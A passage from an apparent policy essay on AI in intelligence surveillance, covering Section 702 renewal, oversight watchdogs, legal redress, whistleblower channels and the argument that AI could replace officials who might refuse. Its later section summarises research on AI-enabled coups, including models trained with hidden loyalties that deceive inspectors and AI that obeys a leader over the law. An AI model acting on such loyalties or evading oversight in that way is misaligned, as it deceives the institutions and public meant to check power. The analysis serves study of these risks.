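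On 26 October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the opinion and the names of the officials responsible for the delay by 6 November. They accused the administration of hoping to get the law renewed while keeping Congress and the public uninformed. IBTimes UK, citing WIRED, reports that none of the seven fact sheets the government issued on Section 702 in March mentioned the court's findings. Four of the government's twice-yearly compliance reports are still classified, though Congress has them.

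The law set a 180-day deadline but no penalty for missing it. Congress could add one by suspending searches for Americans until the opinion is released. The Senate could also release the opinion on its own. Since 1976 it has had a procedure for voting to publish classified information over the president's objection, but it has not used that procedure for this opinion.

Parliaments elsewhere have the same difficulty. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee needs the prime minister's clearance before it publishes a report. It sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in October 2019. He cleared it only after the December election, and the committee published it in July 2020.

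### The case for renewal

Supporters of Section 702 have a strong case for keeping it in some form. The government estimates that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702 collection (Michigan Public, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how much of the information was important or available elsewhere, but critics in Congress rarely deny that the programme is useful. In *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms*, Laperruque (2026) says there is strong support for extending it with new safeguards.

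If the authority lapsed altogether, the government would generally need an individual order for each target once the court's approval ended, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. There were more than 200 targets in 2025 for every application the FISC received in 2017, so agencies would have to drop most of their targets, including people abroad who have useful information but aren't agents of a foreign power.

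Supporters also oppose requiring a warrant to search for information about Americans. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that officials should not need a separate warrant to look at information they had already collected lawfully, especially in cases of terrorism or espionage. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, points to the 56 reforms Congress passed in 2024.

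Baker's argument is stronger for targeted searches by hand than for AI analysis. It assumes that once an agency has a message, reading it reveals little more than the agency was already entitled to know. A model that combines thousands of messages can produce facts about a person that no single message contains. This is why Germany's constitutional court treated analysing data as a separate intrusion from collecting it. The 2024 reforms made real changes, but the filter tools bypassed several of them.

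### Renewal through the defence bill

Since the November 2026 elections, the dispute has been mainly about which Congress should write the new law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at no less than 259–173 in the House and at 56–44 in the Senate. Himes, who is expected to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants the outgoing Congress to renew Section 702 first, because the next one would pass "a very different 702". *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Mike Rounds plans to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

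Negotiators from both chambers write the final defence bill, and members then vote for or against the whole text. A member who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the military's budget plans. In the House, an amendment to require warrants failed on a 212–212 tie in 2024, and House leaders blocked another vote in April 2026. On 12 November a coalition of more than two dozen groups asked Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. In its letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, the coalition argues that AI makes reform more urgent because it makes analysing Americans' data at scale cheaper.

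The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress that delaying renewal would put lives at risk, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters of renewal also worry that officials won't have time to get new court approvals if Congress waits until March. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replies that filing for new approvals extends the old ones until the court rules. Trump has weakened the argument that renewal is urgent by refusing to support it unless Congress also passes his elections bill.

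The outcome was still open in early December. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Warner also wants a renewal this year, while Wyden opposes one without major reforms. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that by 2 December the defence bill was in its last stage of negotiation and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill.

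### The new Congress and the pending bills

If the outgoing Congress doesn't renew Section 702, the new one will have from 3 January to 17 March 2027 to negotiate over it. The Democrats won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they can't force Trump to accept a warrant requirement. But he needs their votes to restore Section 702, and if they do nothing, the collection ends. The Democrats are divided, since Himes and Warner would both prefer to settle the matter before the new Congress begins.

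The new majority will also control the committees' subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. Investigators could start by asking each agency which models it runs on Section 702 data. No public document contains this information.

Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. One House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would require warrants and narrow the range of companies that must help with surveillance. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2023, would require warrants for searches for Americans, but it would also stop agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers and restrict searches of data collected under Executive Order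 12333. A narrower bill on data brokers, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

The wording of a warrant requirement will matter a great deal if analysts use AI. A requirement that applied only to searches by name or address would miss searches by meaning, but one that applied whenever a system was about to show an analyst an American's messages would cover both kinds of search.

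Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The ban would cover the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but not the FBI or ICE.

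## Independent watchdogs and remedies for people affected

Few legislators can spend weeks inside an agency reading its logs, so many democracies give that work to a permanent watchdog. Its staff have security clearances and can look for violations that outsiders cannot detect. Some watchdogs also take complaints from people who suspect an agency is watching them.

### What a watchdog needs

To find out how the nurse got onto the list, a watchdog needs access to the system itself, because the documents the agency sends show only how the system was meant to work. Inspectors have to read the log of the search and put the same question to the model again. They also need a colleague with technical training, since a lawyer can check that someone signed the approval form but may not notice that the ranking treats any call to a charity as a warning sign.

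A watchdog's leaders need security of tenure so that they can report an unwelcome finding without losing their jobs. The watchdog also needs the power to publish its findings so that voters and legislators can act on them. If the minister rejects a finding, the watchdog can get an affected person's entry deleted only if it has the power to bind the agency.

The table compares five kinds of watchdog on these points. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes across the US government. American inspectors general each investigate their own department or agency. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees more than 600 public authorities, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), and the judges who work under him give the second approval in the double lock. Canada's watchdog is the National Security and Intelligence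 Review Agency (NSIRA). The Dutch CTIVD checks what the services do once the separate review board has approved a power.

| Watchdog | Access | Technical staff | Tenure | Publishing | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCLOB | Executive branch records, including classified ones | Some, among fewer than 30 employees | Six-year terms; protection from removal in dispute | Must publish what secrecy law allows | None |
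| US inspectors general | Their agency's records, though its head can block some national security inquiries | Varies by office | President can remove them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | Report to the agency and Congress; often publish a redacted version | None |
| British commissioner | Agencies' records, staff and systems | Inspectors, plus a small panel of outside experts | Three-year renewable terms; removal normally needs a vote of both Houses | Reports to the prime minister, who lays the report in Parliament | Can refuse warrants |
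| NSIRA | Everything except cabinet confidences | Its own technology team | Terms of up to five years; removal only for cause | Annual and special reports to Parliament | None |
| CTIVD | Direct access to systems; staff must answer questions, under oath if necessary | Its own investigators; can hire experts | Six-year terms; removal only on grounds set by law | Must publish unless state secrets prevent it | Some hacking and bulk-data decisions, and complaints |

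The Dutch committee (CTIVD) has unusually strong powers of inspection, but most of its findings are still advice. The temporary law of 2024 made some of its oversight binding, including over extensions to how long the services may use a bulk dataset. The committee's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes a dispute over the services' cybersecurity partnerships with companies. The committee concluded that some of these had no legal basis and began telling the services' leaders so in December 2023, but the ministers disagreed. It took the matter to parliament in February 2025, and the services later promised written rules for early 2026. Partnerships that the committee considered unlawful could therefore continue for more than two years.

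The British commissioner's technical panel has six members, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. The prime minister reappoints the judges for three years at a time, which gives the government some influence over a judge who wants another term. The commissioner's report for 2024 reached Parliament on 16 December 2025, and by then an agency could have replaced its AI model several times.

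### How the American board lost its quorum

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004, on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. The board was originally part of the president's office, but Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. It has five members, no more than three of them from the same party, and needs three for a quorum.

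On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members of the civil liberties oversight board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and were fired, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Trump also removed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, whose term had only days left, leaving the Republican Beth Williams as the only member.

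Most work already under way continued. In October 2024 the full board had adopted rules for operating without a quorum, and staff used them to finish projects it had approved. They published a study of facial recognition at airports in May 2025. In September they reported on new safeguards for signals intelligence and made two recommendations, which the agencies agreed to address within 180 days. PCLOB's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* calls that year the most productive in the agency's history.

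As a result, according to the same report, the board could not issue its second semi-annual report. It offered advice on several projects, but no agency accepted the offer. Staff also fell behind on checking whether agencies had followed earlier recommendations, though the board attributes this to other priorities.

The larger loss was the board's ability to start new work. Williams acknowledged in a speech that the board couldn't officially open projects until two more members joined her. In 2024 it had asked for public comments on AI in counterterrorism, and EPIC was among those that replied. By late 2025 the board was following AI through a working group and "considering various areas for possible oversight", but it could not open an investigation if that group found a system like the one that flagged the nurse.

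In January 2025 Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Trump did not dismiss the Justice Department's inspector general, whose office published its review of FBI searches later that year.

### The litigation and the law on removal

LeBlanc and Felten sued over their removal, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, a former presiding judge of the FISC, ruled it unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate them. Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* reports that he treated the board's loss of a quorum as a reason to rule in their favour, because the public had an interest in independent advice while Congress debated surveillance powers. In July the federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order,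 so the board remained without a quorum.

The appeals court reasoned that a law must explicitly restrict the president's power to remove senior officials, and that this one doesn't, according to Bloomberg Law. The two members reply that Congress made its intention clear in 2007, when it took the board out of the president's office and deleted a clause under which members served at the president's pleasure. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer made this argument to an appeals panel in November 2026. The panel does not appear to have ruled yet.

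Even if they are right about the statute, Congress may have lacked the power to protect them. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator, without cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from such dismissals. The majority reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it.

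The ruling probably applies to dozens of other commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the court upheld protection from removal for governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. The court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head.

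The PCLOB has a better argument than most commissions that its members should be protected from dismissal by the president. The Federal Trade Commission issues binding rules and sues companies, whereas the board can only investigate and advise, which may not count as executive power at all. But the majority also said that if anything more was left of *Humphrey's*, it was overruled. If the board escapes the ruling, it will be because it can't bind anyone. The president would have a stronger claim to dismiss the members of an American watchdog that could order an agency to delete data, because it would look more like an executive body.

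The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to the ruling by requiring commissions to have a quorum before they act. This makes sense for a regulator, because a president who empties its board can't then use it, but it would let a president who dislikes scrutiny disable a watchdog by removing its members. Congress could instead let a single remaining member open investigations, or put the watchdog in the legislative branch alongside Congress's own auditors, where the president could not dismiss its members. Agencies would probably resist giving their secrets to a watchdog in the legislative branch.

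### What watchdogs have found about AI

New Zealand's inspector-general has published one of the fullest recent reviews. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) examines how the country's security service and signals intelligence agency assess, approve and deploy AI, as well as their policies and internal checks. Horsley found that both agencies had been cautious, and that neither let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse.

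Horsley also found that guidance was scattered across the agencies' filing systems and that some documents explained the risks poorly. The agencies told him they were filling some of the gaps. They have set up an expert group to write a risk framework and keep a central list of AI systems. Horsley is discussing with the agencies how his office will continue to inspect their AI.

Horsley's main finding is reassuring but narrower than it seems. The system that flagged the nurse also sorted data for human analysis, and a person decided to watchlist her. The important question is whether that person would have reached the same view without the ranking. Horsley's impression was that staff understood the need to verify the software's output. His public summary does not report any test of how often they caught its mistakes, though the classified version may contain more.

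Two other reviews do not seem to have produced published findings yet. In September 2025 the CTIVD announced a study of how the two Dutch services use AI and automated data analysis, and what risks this poses to citizens. It will then decide whether to investigate the legality of those uses. In October 2025 NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) began looking at how Canadian departments define, use and govern AI. Canada's security service planned to start testing AI for transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). If the reviewers work quickly, they can comment on those tools before staff come to depend on them.

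Many of the findings in a Dutch report on bulk datasets, which the intelligence services' AI may search, concerned weak technical management of the data and weak internal control over who could see it or had seen it. An agency that can't tell which officers opened a dataset will find it even harder to tell which of its data a model used. Ministers accepted most of the report's recommendations, in whole or in part, in the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026).

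In the United States, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviewed how the FBI uses open-source and commercial data. Their November 2025 report disclosed that AI tools, including Clearview AI's facial recognition, had become central to the bureau's counterterrorism work. Swift and Dinzeo (2025), in *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*, write that the report also found that the FBI did not use real-time location data from phone companies. Digital rights groups were still worried by the practices the report described. The FBI does not appear to have announced any change in response.

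### Whether watchdogs only lend approval

Critics of oversight say that a watchdog can make things worse, because the agency can point to the watchdog's existence as proof of control and the public then worries less. The PCLOB's 2026 report on Section 702 partly supports this objection.

Staff published the report on 2 April, shortly before Congress was due to vote on renewal. It praised the programme, found that compliance had improved and raised concern that the FBI was now searching for Americans too rarely. Williams also published an article urging Congress to renew the law. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the report a "BethCLOB report". The Cato Institute (2026) objected that supporters were asking Congress to rely on a board whose legal status was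 before the courts.

The report did contain useful information. According to a favourable summary, The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), it explained the FBI's filter tool and said that the bureau now records and restricts the tool's use. But when the report came out, the FISC's secret opinion, which reportedly covered several agencies' tools, was already 16 days old. A reader who knew only about the FBI's fix would have thought the problem was closer to being solved than it was.

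Williams's board can still criticise an agency. A later staff report concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little influence on where the bureau sent resources, though this criticism is mainly about effectiveness. If the board had included members from both parties, one of them could have published a dissent to the Section 702 report.

The board had much more effect in January 2014, when it had all five members and reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Snowden had exposed. A majority of the board concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis, and the board found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. In a brief supporting LeBlanc and Felten, Members of Congress (2025) called the board's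 report "instrumental". Unlike journalists, the board could read the secret files and test the government's claim that the programme worked.

The British commissioner's office has prompted changes at an intelligence agency without a leak. In 2022 its inspectors found serious failings in how MI5, the domestic security service, had handled an informant known as Agent X, and demanded immediate action. MI5 then made significant changes to its policies and procedures, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*. However, the inspectors did not prevent the original failings, and it later emerged that MI5 had also misled the courts about the case.

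Readers have more reason to trust a watchdog's favourable findings if it sometimes finds against the services it oversees. In early 2026 the CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence oversight committee, reported that the country's services had never investigated anyone merely for criticising the government's coronavirus policy. A few months earlier, it had found three unlawful practices at the civilian service, which had passed on personal data by word of mouth and not recorded this until four years later.

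### What the nurse can find out

So far the watchdog has looked for the problem. The nurse would have to start from its effect on her, knowing only that border officers take her aside whenever she flies.

In the United States, the nurse can write to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme for travellers. If officers have confused her with someone else, the programme can correct the mistake. If there was no mix-up, she will probably get a letter that neither confirms nor denies that she is on a watchlist. The government tells Americans whether they are on the No Fly List, but this doesn't help her because she is still allowed to fly.

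The surveillance law itself requires the government to tell people if it intends to use evidence from Section 702 against them in a trial or similar proceeding. An airport search isn't such a proceeding, so an innocent person on a watchlist may never learn of the surveillance, even though someone charged with a crime may.

Dutch law goes further. Five years after the services use certain intrusive powers on someone, the minister must in principle consider whether to tell that person. This would help the nurse if officers had tapped her phone. It probably wouldn't apply if an AI system had found her in data the services already held, because nobody would have used one of those powers against her in particular.

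### Suing in an American court

A person who sues must first show standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made standing very hard to show for people challenging secret surveillance. The challengers were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to target. Some had begun flying overseas to talk in person.

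By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because the threatened injury was not "certainly impending". It would happen only if:

1. the government decided to target their foreign contacts;
2. it used Section 702 and not some other power;
3. the FISC approved the procedures;
4. the interception worked;
5. it picked up the challengers' own conversations.

The majority considered this chain too speculative and said the challengers could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that the interception was about as likely as most things people expect to happen. Both sides were partly guessing, because only the government knew whether the interception was happening, and it would not say.

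The nurse is in a stronger position because the airport stops are a real injury. She could probably challenge her apparent watchlisting. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his case over the No Fly List even after the government had taken him off it. But to challenge the AI search, she would have to show that it led to the stops, and the agency holds the evidence. Germany avoids this problem by letting people challenge the law directly.

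Even if she gets past standing, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case brought by the widows of three men who had died in a military plane crash. The government refused to produce the accident report, and the court accepted the refusal without reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

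The state secrets privilege can end a case. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, sued over NSA surveillance of internet traffic. In 2021 a federal appeals court found that it had produced enough evidence of standing to proceed, but dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a procedure for judges to examine secret evidence in private, but in 2022 the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fazaga* that this procedure does not displace the privilege.

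An AI system would make this harder. Even if a judge agreed to read the nurse's file in private, the file might contain a rank and a paragraph but no reason for the rank. The judge would need an expert with a security clearance, and the supplier might claim that the model's workings were a trade secret.

### Britain's tribunal

In 2000, Britain's Parliament created a specialist court for such complaints, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Someone in the nurse's position can complain without paying a fee or proving that anyone watched her. She does need some basis for thinking she is at risk of surveillance, but repeated stops at the border would probably be enough.

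The tribunal can require the agencies to search their files and hand over what they find. When a case raises a legal question, it often assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and hears public argument on whether that conduct would be lawful. It then examines in secret what actually happened. This lets it rule on the law without revealing whether the agency watched a particular person, which American courts have largely failed to do. The tribunal can also cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy records and award compensation.

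Some claimants win. In 2023 the tribunal found that MI5 had unlawfully kept people's data for years despite knowing of serious failings in how it stored the material. In December 2024 it ruled that two police forces had unlawfully spied on the journalists Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, and awarded each journalist £4,000.

The tribunal tells a losing claimant only that it has made no determination in her favour. This may mean that the agency holds nothing on her or that it watched her lawfully. If the tribunal had the nurse's record and considered the search lawful, she would get the same answer and the airport stops would continue.

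The tribunal also depends on truthful answers from the agencies. It was one of the courts that MI5 misled in the Agent X case, which came to light because a BBC journalist had kept a record of what an officer told him. Where AI is involved, even an honest answer could mislead the tribunal. Staff who searched for the nurse's name would find her entry, because she ranked ninth. For a resident who ranked forty-first, the system may have compared years of calls and journeys without saving anything, so the agency would truthfully report that it had no record of him.

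## What happens when AI replaces officials who could refuse

Courts and watchdogs get most of what they know about an agency from its staff. Staff have also limited surveillance directly, because watching a population used to take many people, and any of them could refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell someone outside. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and even more informers in a country of about 16 million. If software does the listening, reading and filing, a government that wants to misuse an agency needs fewer people to cooperate.

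### Refusal and disclosure by staff

In March 2004 the secret surveillance programme that had worried Senator Rockefeller came up for renewal. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, so the decision fell to his deputy, James Comey. Comey doubted the programme was legal and refused to sign, according to PBS Frontline's *How Obama's FBI Pick Tried to Stop Warrantless Wiretapping*. Two of President Bush's aides then went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature instead, and Comey hurried to get there first (Los Angeles Times, *Panel told of a sickbed face-off*). Ashcroft backed his deputy. He and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, threatened to resign, and Bush told the Justice Department to change the programme, according to Comey's testimony in The Washington Times (2007).

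Comey's refusal mattered because the procedure called for his department's signature. But he testified that the White House at first renewed the programme without it. The threat of resignations probably mattered more, since Bush could not easily have replaced his most senior law enforcement officials in an election year.

Junior staff are easier to replace. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, publicly refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians. The army dismissed them from reserve duty and the unit carried on. Junior staff have more influence when they tell outsiders what they have seen. In 1970, Christopher Pyle, a former captain in army intelligence, revealed in a magazine article that the US Army had 1,500 agents watching protesters.

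Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 led to a change in the law. They included a secret FISC order that made part of the phone company Verizon hand over records of all its customers' calls. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could show that the government was collecting its call records. The challengers in *Clapper* had been unable to show that they were under surveillance. A federal appeals court held the collection unlawful in May 2015. The next month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk programme and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA then needed the FISC's approval to obtain records linked to a particular number.

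A disclosure can also lead legislators to permit what an agency was doing. In December 2005, the *New York Times* revealed the programme that Comey had refused to renew, and Congress eventually responded with Section 702, which gave much of that surveillance a legal basis. But Congress had to debate the surveillance, and the FISC had to approve the procedures.

### Protected channels for whistleblowers

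Suppose a translator at the agency that flagged the nurse notices that the messages on her screen now come from the organisers of a strike. If she worked in the United States, a 1998 law would let her complain without breaking secrecy rules:

1. She reports an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a violation of law, to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible.
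3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, she can go to the committees herself, but she must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions on protecting secrets.

This procedure has worked against a president. In August 2019 an intelligence official complained that Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence, on the advice of Justice Department lawyers, did not send it to Congress within the required seven days. The committees received it in late September, after the dispute had become public, and it led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. He later dismissed other inspectors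 general, which gives potential whistleblowers more reason to doubt that the person receiving their complaint can act on it.

The translator has other reasons to hesitate. The law forbids her agency to punish her for a proper complaint, but if the agency does so anyway, she generally can't sue in an ordinary court and has to seek redress from inspectors general. She could lose her security clearance and with it her career. The law also doesn't count disagreements about policy as urgent concerns, so if a minister has lawfully widened the system's purposes to cover strikes, the translator may have nothing to report that qualifies.

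None of these protections applies if she goes to a newspaper. The government charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, which doesn't let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public interest. He has lived in Russia since 2013. Canada allows a narrow public-interest defence, generally only for staff who first complained internally and then to its review agency, NSIRA, and didn't get a response in reasonable time.

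Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo to a newspaper in 2003. In the memo, the NSA asked GCHQ to help it spy on United Nations delegates before the vote on invading Iraq. Prosecutors charged her and then dropped the case. Agencies are now testing AI for translation, so fewer translators may see such messages in future.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

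Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could let a leader do almost entirely without other people's cooperation. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. It can happen suddenly, by force, or through an elected leader gradually removing the checks on his power.

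Without AI, both military coups and power grabs by elected leaders need many helpers. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain how a minority of soldiers can take over. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters seize radio stations and announce that the army has already joined them. But they still need some soldiers, and later they need a country that functions. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government handed back power because so much of society had stopped cooperating. An elected leader who wants to rule alone also needs supporters, and they want a justification they can defend.

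Forethought's authors identify three ways in which AI could remove this constraint, and each has a counterpart in intelligence work.

An organisation could replace its staff with AI systems that follow one person's orders. Forethought does not expect this by default, because governments will face pressure to make AI obey the law. The danger is greater in a crisis, when a leader can demand quick deployment, or if nobody has decided what the system should do when an order conflicts with the law. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that AI loyal to the president might even be legal, since the president commands the armed forces. Davidson replied that this would go against the intent of the US constitution, but he was not confident that the text ruled it out.

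In an intelligence agency, an AI system that always followed orders would search for strike organisers if told to, just as it would for terrorists. Governments also have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. A minister who could never have spared 200 analysts to go through a union's phone records might use software to search them, without asking for new powers.

Someone could train an AI system to have a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly serves a person or group while appearing to serve the agency. Forethought thinks executives at AI companies are most likely to try this, because they could have one generation of models build the loyalty into the next. A disloyal model used across several agencies could mislead all of them, whereas a disloyal employee can mislead colleagues only about the files he handles. The model might leave certain people out of its answers,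 and inspectors might miss the omission if they used the same model to check the logs. When Forethought published its report, AI deception was still basic and easy to detect, and hiding a loyalty in a prominent model without colleagues noticing would have been very difficult. Forethought expects both to change as AI takes over the work of building AI.

A few people could have much stronger AI than everyone else. Forethought expects this partly because fewer companies may develop frontier AI in the future, and those companies may keep their most dangerous models from the public and even from most of their own employees. A small group could then use these models to plan political strategy or break into computer systems while its opponents had nothing comparable.

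Intelligence agencies already have an advantage over outsiders, even with ordinary AI models. An opposition party can subscribe to the same chatbot as the government, but it can't get the intercepted calls, border files and location records that the government's version can search.

### How the number of people matters

A simple calculation shows how much protection the government might lose by needing fewer people, or how much the rest of society might. Suppose a programme is clearly wrong and needs n people, each of whom independently refuses or discloses it with probability p. Then

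chance that nobody objects = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each official independently has a 1% chance of refusing to go along with a leader, the chance that all 500 officials go along is about 0.7%. With only five officials, it is about 95%, even though the five are no less principled than the 500.

In practice people in one agency don't decide independently. They have passed the same vetting and heard the same legal advice, and those most likely to object may have left or never applied. Suppose there is an even chance that a lawyer's memo convinces everyone that the programme is lawful, in which case nobody objects. If it fails to convince them, each person objects with probability 2%. The average is still 1%, but the results are quite different:

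| People needed | Nobody objects, if they decide independently | Nobody objects, if the memo may convince everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 61% | 68% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% |

When people share beliefs, even 500 of them give much weaker protection. Replacing most of them with AI still removes some of that protection, but less than the simple model suggests.

People can also encourage each other to refuse. Ashcroft and Mueller threatened to resign along with Comey, and a clerk who would never object alone might join ten colleagues who already had. A large workforce is more likely to include someone who objects first and leads others to join.

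The probability that each person objects also depends on what they could lose by objecting. *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, a philosophy article, makes the general point that people are likely to reveal a secret when they have little to lose and much to gain. A government can make leaking riskier by prosecuting leakers. It can also find a leaker much more easily among five people than among 500, and it can choose the five for their loyalty. An estimate of 1% per person may therefore be too high for a hand-picked group.

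### How often people disclose secrets

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used three real cases to estimate the probability of a leak. One was PRISM, the programme under which the NSA obtains Section 702 data from internet companies. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA staff could have exposed PRISM, and that it ran for six years before Snowden did. He also assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least 50%, which implies that each person had at least about a four in a million chance of exposing it each year. Over six years, that minimum is about 400 times lower than the 1% in the example above.

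At that rate, his formula gives 500 people about a 98% chance of keeping a secret for ten years, so cutting the group to five would make little difference. The rate from the FBI laboratory scandal, in which a chemist exposed unsound forensic evidence, is about 60 times higher. At that higher rate, 500 people would have about a 32% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, while five people would have about a 99% chance.

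Neither rate is reliable enough to say how much protection a large staff gives. Most NSA employees probably didn't know about PRISM, so the true leak rate among those who did could be much higher. If only 1,000 knew, it would be 30 times higher. But Grimes could use only secrets that came out, which makes people look more likely to talk than they are. The model also counts leaks but not quiet refusals. It treats leaks as independent, as does the later version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

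Past cases also suggest that officials rarely refuse. Many FBI agents knew about COINTELPRO, but it took a burglary to expose it. Most Stasi employees kept doing their jobs until the state collapsed. If so, replacing a large staff with AI can't remove much of a check.

But counting disclosures misses the programmes that nobody started. A leader who expects officials to refuse may never give the order, and a minister may drop a plan because it would look terrible in a newspaper. Nobody can count these cases, so AI could weaken this restraint without anyone noticing. Staff may also refuse only extreme orders, in which case their routine work is a poor guide to what they would do in a crisis. After years of routine surveillance in East Germany, security forces in Leipzig stood by on 9 October 1989 while some 70,000 people demonstrated, even though many had expected them to shoot.

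### What AI can replace now

All of Forethought's main scenarios involve AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time but plausible within five or ten years. The gap has narrowed since, most clearly in hacking. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first.

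Access to this dangerous capability was restricted, but the restriction was meant to help defenders, and several competing companies received the model. AI's skill at political strategy is harder to assess. Davidson expected AI to learn it later than coding or mathematics, because people can't quickly tell whether a political plan has worked. No government has robots that could replace its soldiers and police, so a coup without human help is still some way off.

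The experiments in re-identifying and profiling people suggest that much less capable AI can replace the people who do the office work of surveillance. An agency would still need people to buy and run the systems, but far fewer people would see the material.

People would still have to act on most of the intelligence. Border officers would take the nurse aside, and police would arrest the strike organisers. They could refuse, but the officer at the airport sees only that the nurse is on a list. He doesn't know whether she was listed because of a bomb plot, some hospital beds or a strike, so he has no grounds for objecting. The software replaced the translators and analysts who might have known. This risk doesn't depend on superhuman AI, and it could arise in an agency where nobody is planning a coup.

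### Objections and replies

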